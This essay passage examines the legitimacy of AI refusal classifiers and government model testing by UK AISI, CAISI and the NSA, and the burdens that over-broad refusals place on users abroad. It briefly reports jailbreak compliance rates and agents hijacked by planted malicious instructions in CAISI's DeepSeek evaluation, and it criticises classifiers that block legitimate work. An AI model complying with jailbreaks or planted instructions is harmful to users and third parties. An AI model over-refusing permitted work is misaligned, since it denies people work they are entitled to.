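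Raz's account supports the nuclear classifier quite strongly. Nearly everyone has reason not to help build a nuclear weapon, and very few people know which details would help. A novelist researching a thriller would probably do better to trust a line drawn with the National Nuclear Security Administration's help than to guess. The case is weaker for debugging, because an experienced programmer usually knows more about her own code and intentions than a classifier can detect. Raz accepts that authority can bind one person and not another. A developer that applies one classifier to nearly everybody can't easily make such distinctions, although access programmes for vetted scientists are an attempt to do so.

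The developer could reply that it cannot see the programmer's intentions. She also has reason to want hospitals to be safe from hackers, and a classifier that stops attackers will sometimes stop her. Some philosophers argue that fairness requires people who benefit from a reasonably just joint effort to carry a fair share of its burdens. Robert Nozick objected that if neighbours take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker, a resident who enjoys the broadcasts does not thereby owe them a day at the microphone. Defenders of the fairness argument answer that protection from serious harm is much more important than entertainment, so people can owe a contribution to it even if they did not ask for it.

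That answer is convincing if the protection works and the burden is reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier prevents one attack on a hospital for every 10,000 harmless requests it blocks, and that each block wastes ten minutes. The total is about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which is a reasonable burden for preventing the attack. But if attackers can get the same help from a weaker model, the classifier prevents nothing and those hours are wasted. Even when the total is reasonable, it falls mostly on programmers and scientists, some of whom may bear an unreasonable share.

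Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The institutes could be most useful in meeting this condition, because their tests can help people who cannot examine the safeguards themselves. The tests help these people only if they are published, however, and even published tests rarely cover the policy itself. Placani doubts that people can meet Raz's condition in general, partly because they may have no way to compare the value of being right with the value of deciding for themselves.

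Other philosophers think that people can do better by obeying someone who still has no authority over them. The encyclopedia describes Thomas Christiano's example of George, who opposes the Nazis but takes a job running their weapons factory because he will do it worse than anyone else they could hire. Following their orders helps George act on his own good reasons, yet it seems perverse to conclude that the Nazis have rightful authority over him.

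Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain why democratic decisions give people reasons to comply. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also rejects Raz's test as a test of legitimate democratic authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considered the complaint that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. CAISI has no such bond with a user in Kenya, so if these critics are right, even excellent advice from CAISI could not give a rule authority over her.

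A developer could point out that users consent when they accept its terms. This consent is more explicit than the kind some philosophers infer from living in a country, and users can withdraw it by closing their accounts. David Hume compared consent inferred from residence to that of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Users' agreement to the terms is a good reason to accept that the company may decline some requests, but it is weak evidence that they have accepted a classifier whose rules they cannot read or the advice of an agency they have never heard of.

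### Standards for institutions that reach across borders

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that states create by agreement, such as the World Trade Organization, so their standards for legitimacy need some adapting to fit a company. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends on the communities that must accept an institution's authority and on wider social norms. The virologists, programmers and security officials affected by a refusal rule may well expect different things from it.

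Buchanan and Keohane argue that the agreement of states alone does not make a global rule legitimate, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. They think an institution usually needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but that even this is not enough, because democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners and voters lose influence at each step of delegation. In Britain the steps would run from a voter to a member of Parliament, a minister, UK AISI, a developer that may ignore the institute's advice, and a classifier. The British voter has little influence left by the last step, and a Kenyan voter is not part of the process.

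The two authors therefore add three tests of substance:

- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed.
- Its conduct must broadly match its declared procedures and goals.

Blocking a debugging request does not violate a basic human right. The comparison with alternatives is a harder test to pass. Once Anthropic had found a narrower biology rule that still generally caught harmful requests, it would have had trouble defending the broader block. The test of conduct is relevant to Washington, where officials describe their reviews as voluntary. If they regularly punished companies that declined a review, that description would be false and the scheme would fail the test.

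Outsiders need information to apply any of these tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what people would need to judge it. They compare it to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. UK AISI often examines a model but tells only the developer what problems it found.

They allow exceptions to this presumption, and an institution with serious faults may keep its legitimacy if the alternative is bad enough. That could excuse secrecy about the indicators of nuclear weapons work, but not easily secrecy about how officials choose trusted partners.

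Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who should hold an institution to account. They suggest adapting a procedure that domestic agencies use, in which the agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and responds to them. A developer could do this for its refusal policies, and UK AISI or CAISI could publish comments alongside everyone else's. Foreign users could then object before a policy took effect, although the developer could still ignore their objections.

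### Participation, process and results

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) divides legitimacy into three kinds. "Input" legitimacy comes from people's participation and representation, and "output" legitimacy from policies that work for them. Between them is "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to the groups it affects. In the European Union, people participate mainly through national politics, while the Union itself runs much of the process and produces many of the results.

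Government testing of AI models mostly improves results. The fixes OpenAI made after UK AISI's reports benefit people who will never hear about them. The testing also improves the process somewhat, because someone outside the company has examined the safeguards, but it gives users no part in deciding what a model should refuse.

Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, calls good process indispensable but no substitute for participation or results, so more testing cannot make up for a lack of either. Process, participation and results can support one another, however. If a developer collected complaints from blocked programmers and used them to retrain its classifier, wider participation would produce fewer false positives.

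In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes delegated authority, which states hand to private bodies, from entrepreneurial authority, which private bodies build by persuading others to adopt their rules. Developers' refusal rules are closer to the entrepreneurial kind, since no legislature asked Anthropic or OpenAI to write them. Testing by an institute does not turn them into delegated rules, because the institute has no power to set refusal rules and so cannot delegate it.

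The match is imperfect because a developer does not have to persuade users to adopt a rule that its software enforces. Green's distinction better fits the jailbreak scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because other companies can choose whether to adopt it. If Congress required everyone to use the scale and assigned the four companies to maintain it, the companies would be exercising delegated authority, and voters could hold Congress responsible for that choice.

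### The main arguments and their replies

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that a rule is probably better when it is informed by what officials know about weapons and skilled attackers. Critics can accept this and still object that understanding a danger does not determine how much legitimate work to give up to reduce it.

Elected governments also have a better claim to speak for the public than companies, because ministers answer to Parliament and the president answers to voters. But UK AISI disclaims responsibility for releases, and the White House has said that such decisions belong entirely to the companies. Voters cannot easily punish officials for decisions those officials say they did not make. If governments want their democratic standing to support these rules, they have to accept some responsibility for them.

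A company does not need a mandate to decline a request, so the lack of one looks less serious as long as the company presents the rule as its own. That justification no longer holds if the company tells users that governments stand behind the rule, because it is then claiming public backing that no public body has given.

Danger and urgency may justify acting without a mandate. Models that can break into a hardened network unaided are already on sale, and no world body is ready to test them. Philosophers the encyclopedia calls functionalists hold that some goals, such as rescuing people from violence and disorder, are urgent enough to justify authority without consent. A. John Simmons objects that if a state annexed part of its neighbour and then governed it well, the good government would not seem to make the annexation rightful. Functionalists reply that real annexations bring injustice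 and violence, which may explain why even the imaginary one seems wrong.

A safety classifier is a much smaller imposition than an annexation, and the danger is real and urgent, so the functionalist case is fairly strong for weapons and serious hacking. It is weaker for the many harmless requests close to those subjects that developers also block. Urgency also justifies a temporary rule with a review date better than a permanent one. The existing institutes can publish their criteria even without a world regulator.

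Developers and officials can fairly argue that publishing a rule in detail would help attackers. They could still publish error rates, the date of each change and which bodies asked for it.

An appeals process could have reviewers examine a random sample of complaints and make the developer correct recurring mistakes. A hearing for each refusal would be impractical because a model answers so many requests, and many blocked users can rephrase the question or try another model.

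The hardest objection to answer is that most users cannot vote in Britain or the United States. Supporters can reply that people everywhere benefit when hackers find it harder to attack a hospital, and that countries often use products designed to other countries' safety rules. Foreigners may gain from a rule, but they still have no say in how much they give up for it. And while a government can inspect an imported car and refuse to let it on the road, few governments have early access to the leading models or the staff to test them.

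### A legislature that licenses private standard-setters

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an arrangement that would settle the question of permission much more clearly. Under a new statute, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers could choose to join, and those certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

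Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, so the government could authorise several certifiers with different methods, prices and technical standards. The certifiers would assess the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, because individual models change too quickly to be a good basis for regulation. Ball suggests that such a system might encourage safeguards such as resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving the government models to test for national security risks. CAISI could therefore keep testing much as it does now.

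In Green's terms, this would be delegated authority. Legislators would vote on who may certify a developer and what the developer gets in return, and voters could blame the legislators if the system failed. At present, officials can influence a refusal through an arrangement that no one has voted on.

Competition between certifiers recreates a problem with credit ratings, where a bond's issuer could go to a more lenient agency. Ball includes protections against certifiers lowering their standards to compete, but their effect would depend on how well the government enforced them.

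The legal protection also disadvantages people outside the bargain. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital might be unable to sue the developer. The scheme would also do little for the blocked programmer. Certifiers would look mainly for carelessness about misuse, which would give a cautious developer another reason to refuse too much. Legislators could correct for this by requiring certifiers to measure how often developers block legitimate requests and to hear complaints from users in any country. Without such a provision, the scheme would give the rules a clear public mandate in one country but do very little for everyone else.

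### What people accept

Surveys measure sociological legitimacy, so they can show whom people trust but not whether the trust is deserved. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Several of the countries were EU members, which probably raised the EU's score. Even so, an American agency's approval may not reassure most users abroad, and it could make a rule more acceptable in one country and less acceptable in another.

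Pew asked about regulation, which people may judge differently from testing, and it conducted the survey before Washington restricted Fable 5. A large majority of Britons told YouGov they wanted UK AISI to have statutory powers, but that does not show that they approve of the present voluntary arrangement.

Experiments can separate the reasons for people's trust better than ordinary polls. The political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) gave people in four countries differing descriptions of international organisations. Both how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed affected whether people considered it legitimate. That fits Schmidt's view that process still matters when results are good, but the experiment concerned organisations of states. People might judge companies' private rules differently, whether or not officials have tested them.

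None of these studies directly tests whether an institute's endorsement makes people accept an AI developer's rule. To test this, researchers could show the same refusal to randomly chosen groups in several countries. One group would learn only that the company wrote the rule, another that CAISI had tested the safeguards, a third that UK AISI had, and a fourth that a licensed private body had certified the company. They should also ask participants what they think the test covered. If people trust the rule more because they wrongly believe CAISI approved it, the endorsement has made the rule more popular but no more legitimate.

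### A blocked request in Nairobi

Suppose that in early July 2026 a programmer at a payments company in Nairobi asks Fable 5 why her code keeps crashing. The cause is a type of memory error that attackers sometimes exploit. The classifier that Anthropic added during its talks with the US government flags her request, and Fable passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. She is told about the switch, but the answer is less useful and she loses an afternoon.

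Anthropic made the decision in that it trained the classifier and switched it on. It did so under pressure from the export ban, and CAISI tested the result. But there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or in Washington decided to block requests like hers. Her request failed as a side effect of blocking something else, so no one may ever have had to justify refusing it.

She can find out some of the reasons, since Anthropic announced what the classifier was for and warned of more false positives. But officials never published their evidence about the bypass, so she cannot tell whether losing an afternoon protected almost nobody or was her fair share of the burden of keeping a dangerous tool from attackers. CAISI could have helped her judge by publishing a paragraph on how serious the bypass was, without explaining how it worked.

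Her best chance of a remedy is with Anthropic, which promised to reduce false positives over the following weeks and does not want to lose paying customers. Neither the Commerce Department nor CAISI has any known duty to consider her complaint, and she would have little hope in an American court. Her own government has slightly more standing, because Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its officials could raise the general problem with their American and British counterparts, but the network could not overrule a developer.

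She still has a good reason not to look for a jailbreak, because a method that works for her could also work for a criminal if it spread. That reason would be just as strong if no official had tested the model. The government's review would give her a further reason to accept the block only if she could see the reviewers' findings, or if the reviewers were accountable to people like her.

A few changes would improve her position without giving her a vote. Anthropic could use the notice on her screen to explain that it had tightened the classifier after a US government review, and link to a short public explanation and the latest estimate of false positives. She could report the block as a mistake. Each quarter, reviewers independent of both Anthropic and the Commerce Department could check a random sample of these reports, including some from outside the United States, and publish how many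 of the blocks were justified. Anthropic would then have to narrow the classifier or explain publicly why it would not.

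## Whose security priorities enter rules that apply worldwide?

The classifier that would have delayed a programmer in Nairobi for an afternoon came out of talks between an American company and the American government. No officials from other countries are known to have taken part, but the classifier also screened their citizens' requests. Officials can bring national aims into a global product through the risks they choose to test, the thresholds they set, the people they share results with, and the organisations they help select as early users.

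### What the mandates say

In 2023 UK AISI planned to evaluate AI's effects on society as well as its dangerous abilities. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, the science department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber attacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but the new focus would protect Britain's citizens "and those of our allies".

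CAISI has a more openly national purpose. When Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it work that has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The same centre that looks for weaknesses in American models was to assess rival countries' AI, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

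This is part of a wider policy under President Trump, whose July 2025 order states that the United States must ensure that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces the order's purpose clause, which gives stronger relations with allies and continued "technological dominance" as the reasons. In the June 2026 order that set up the voluntary reviews, the White House promised an "America First cybersecurity effort" that would enhance "our global AI dominance".

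This language doesn't make the test results wrong, because the wording of the president's order that led to the test doesn't affect whether a model can break into a simulated network. Governments also normally put their own citizens first, and Kenya's would presumably do the same if it had a testing institute of this size.

But the mandates do affect which tests officials run. OpenAI and Anthropic get free expert reports on how their models could help with weapons and hacking, so they have good reason to fix those weaknesses first. A government that worried more about scams in Swahili or bad medical advice in Hindi would need its own testers and access to the models to have the same influence. The models' worldwide safeguards are therefore probably strongest against the dangers that most worry the British and American governments.

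### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

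The security findings are useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, including people in China. The propaganda measure is useful too, but CAISI has not been assigned to count how often American models repeat the US government's narratives. An Indonesian ministry that wanted to compare the two countries' models for political slant would learn from CAISI only about the Chinese ones.

Lutnick presented CAISI's results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Because American AI is itself foreign to most of the world, a reader abroad could reasonably want another country's institute to repeat the work, even if CAISI's staff measured everything correctly. Repeating it is possible for DeepSeek's open models but much harder for the leading American models.

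### Which governments could test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to a New York Times report of 24 May. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar institutes, but none could check the British results on the model itself.

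The European Commission, the EU's executive, had been asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The US government may have been part of the reason. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reported that American officials had blocked wider distribution on security grounds, and a source in The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026) expected the EU to need US government approval. But OpenAI was already sharing its cyber model with the Commission's AI Office, so the US government was evidently not stopping every American company from dealing with the EU, and some of the delay was probably Anthropic's choice.

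At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to make ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Anthropic also offered the model to 150 more companies in 15 countries, subject to its security requirements. The US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. On 1 July, after the ban had ended, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

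ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency also had access to GPT-6 Astra and that the talks with Anthropic lasted five months. The agency still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). Five months is a long wait in this field, because UK AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles in about that time.

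The EU could also invoke a law. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA got access a few weeks after the powers began, but Anthropic had promised it before then, so the law may not have made the difference. At a hearing in July, members of the European Parliament questioned Europe's reliance on AI suppliers (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). Most countries depend on the same suppliers but don't have the EU's market or law to bargain with.

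Late access does less damage when the chosen partners maintain widely used software. If a company in California uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a common operating system, a hospital in Lagos is safer as soon as it installs the update. But nobody in California is likely to check the payroll system that a Nigerian firm wrote for that hospital. Somebody in Nigeria would need the model to do so, and the June order's only examples of institutions that should get help with access are American.

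### The secret weaknesses in encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find two new cryptographic attacks, and the company published both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December, the company was handling newer discoveries very differently.

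Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately with unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the US government. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had made such discoveries and said they did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*).

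The NSA had reportedly already asked the companies for much more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, and Anthropic had done so in October. The Reuters sources also said that the agency was considering three further measures:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
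- a first look for the NSA at any significant finding;
- limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with commercial models.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to pause, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

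The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December did not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

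Those safeguards will apply to customers everywhere, including a doctoral student in Bangalore writing a thesis on breaking ciphers. It isn't known whether the companies added them because the NSA asked, but they closely match one of the measures Reuters described. The statement names no other government that the companies consulted. Of the refusal rules that officials are publicly known to have discussed with developers, this one has the clearest link to one country's intelligence service.

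The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. If it learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could warn American networks and also read foreign messages until other countries caught up. The US government routinely makes this kind of choice, through a formal process for deciding when to disclose a software flaw and when to keep it for spying. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the new discoveries in this way, and its public call to change encryption will help foreigners too. Still, foreign organizations, such as a bank in Frankfurt, have good reason to want someone besides the NSA to see the findings.

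Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the theory of cryptography, accepts part of the case for secrecy in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, and careful disclosure when people need time to repair their systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust encryption because experts have tried openly to break it for decades, and nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's freedom, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement, which would be odd if they had stopped their own research at the NSA's request.

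Sam Altman defended the government's role on a podcast the next day. He called encryption a special case and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". That argument is reasonable for the first weeks after a discovery, when an early leak could do real harm, but it is less convincing as a reason for one government to decide which researchers worldwide may use AI to study encryption. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so the clearance proposal could exclude many of the people best able to judge a finding.

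Independent experts have already shown another way to do this. Before Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, it shared them with outside cryptographers as well as the US government. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which concluded that the attack would take more computing than known attacks. The group did not assess the secret weaknesses, which the companies say are unrelated. It could probably review those too under a confidentiality agreement, and its members wouldn't all have to be American.

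The remedy for the weaknesses is also American. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight American companies promised to help organisations and governments "across the internet" adopt the standards of NIST, CAISI's parent body. Trump's 2025 export order called for something close to this. Foreigners have some reason to be cautious, because in 2014 NIST had to withdraw its support for a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a secret weakness into it. But a national standard can be acceptable abroad when outsiders can check it. NIST chose the post-quantum methods through an open competition, European researchers helped design the winners, and anyone can study the mathematics.

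Outsiders cannot check what the NSA does with unreleased models. VandeHei reported that it examines them more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He praised this as "smart, proactive thinking". He did not name the models or his sources. The White House had said in July that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. If he is right, people in every country are choosing from models that an American spy agency has already filtered, and they don't know which ones are missing or why.

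### The case that these priorities are everyone's

Many of these harms would cross borders. COVID-19 spread to nearly every country and killed millions of people, and an engineered virus could do the same. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Poorer countries might suffer most from either, since they have fewer hospitals and fewer people who can repair computers.

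Governments have also agreed for decades that biological and chemical weapons should be banned. The Biological Weapons Convention has about 190 member states and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. When Claude refuses to help someone build such a weapon, it serves a goal that Kenya's government is already legally bound to pursue, and the refusal would be justified even if no Kenyan official knew about it.

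On this view, Britain and the United States should do the testing without waiting for every country to have an institute, because they already have the staff, the secret information and the access. Other countries then benefit without paying, and their officials might well have chosen the same priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Chinese companies, European universities and African organisations. It ranks criminal misuse and threats to critical systems among the most pressing concerns, but gives equal rank to the integrity of information, which neither the British nor the American institute treats as central.

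This argument is very strong when applied to help with making weapons or attacking a hospital. Few users have an honest reason to want such help, and almost no government would defend their right to it. The argument is a weaker defence of the other things officials do in the name of those dangers. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. It relied on a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly known about for years and kept secret for its own spying. The attack is good evidence that countries share an interest in computer security and that a national agency may not act on that interest.

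### Where the agreement ends

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions protect peaceful research, and member states have argued for decades about where such research becomes weapons work. Both conventions promise countries access to materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. About 40 mostly wealthy states coordinate their export controls on chemicals and biological equipment through the Australia Group, and some developing countries complain that these controls break that promise. A country can therefore agree that nobody should build a biological weapon and still object to a classifier that keeps its virologists from using the best AI models.

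Expert bodies have disagreed about this kind of research too. In 2011, two teams studied how bird flu might spread between mammals. An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals leave out the details. Two months later, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the work in full after a delay, partly because countries with outbreaks could use it to watch for dangerous mutations. The American board then changed its position, and the journals published both papers in 2012. The two bodies had given different weight to misuse and to public health, as people from a weapons agency and a health ministry might if they wrote a refusal rule together.

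Countries agree even less about security tools. Nearly every country makes it a crime to break into a hospital's network, but engineers look for weaknesses in their own systems with the same programs that criminals use. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates controls on military and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict exports of "intrusion software". Security researchers protested that the rule would stop them from reporting flaws across borders. In response, the members exempted such reports in 2017. Users blocked by an AI developer's classifier have no comparable forum for their objections, though a developer can retrain a classifier much faster than 40 states can amend a list.

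Secrecy towards foreigners has the weakest claim to universal support. Keeping a dangerous method from criminals can benefit everyone, but keeping it from another country's health ministry or cybersecurity agency withholds it from an agency that protects the people the rule is supposed to help. Even this is sometimes justified, because a secret is harder to keep when 50 governments know it, and some of those governments run weapons programmes. Those are reasons to choose recipients carefully, but they don't explain why a Canadian accountant had to lose Fable in June, or why British testers reportedly had to wait 17 days for models in September.

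Rost offers a useful test for such cases, based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination. The people a decision affects should have a practical way to challenge, review and override it. Rost rated six arrangements, including UK AISI, and found this condition and the need for public justification under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a faulty system. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgments. Still, the biologist whose research is restricted by an American rule would have none of the three remedies, even if the rule were sensible.

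### What other countries can join

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the most obvious place for wider participation. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded it in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its work, because the members compare testing methods and have no joint power over any model.

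Their joint tests can still broaden what developers pay attention to. In 2025, Singapore's institute published an exercise in which network members tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Testing only in English would have missed this, and it matters to people in Kenya whether a model that refuses to help a fraudster in English will help one in Swahili. But anyone could download the models used in the exercise, and the network's rules don't entitle Kenya to test the next Mythos or to read what UK AISI found in it.

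The EU comes closest to sharing decisions among countries. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a powerful model, require changes to it, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists the risks they must assess, including weapons, cyber attacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted the code in public after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. This gives the 27 member countries a common say over which risks count, and a published text that they can dispute.

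Developers still have considerable freedom under the code, since they set their own levels of acceptable risk and the Commission judges whether these are adequate. The EU, like the US, is also a powerful jurisdiction with its own interests. If a developer changed its model worldwide to satisfy the EU, the biologist in Nairobi could at least read the rules, but she would have no vote in the EU, just as she has none in the US.

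The United Nations includes nearly every country but has the least influence over models. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence on AI, and a yearly forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing any, and the panel can't make a developer hand over a model. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still give a country with no institute of its own advice that doesn't come from the developers or the developers' home government.

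Altman has called for a standards forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body, according to CEPA. CEPA also noted that Japan is leading an AI safety project for the G7 group of wealthy democracies. An American forum would have the best access to the companies, but it would be more acceptable abroad if foreign members could vote on the standards rather than only attend meetings or share a testing method.

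Many governments would first need people who could use such a vote well. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI and found most of them much better at setting up institutions than at technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They proposed coordinated evaluations with evidence that others could review, joint responses to incidents, and help for countries with less capacity. These proposals again mostly involve sharing methods and information, but they matter because a government that can't interpret a test has little hope of influencing the threshold.

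In the meantime, the institutes could involve other members of the network in some decisions without revealing secrets. Before UK AISI or CAISI advised a developer to block a new kind of request, it could send members a general description of the danger and of the legitimate work the block might disrupt. Kenya's officials could then ask their own biologists and programmers what they would lose. Governments mostly tell developers what their models should refuse, and hardly any official body, national or international, is responsible for telling them when their models refuse too much.
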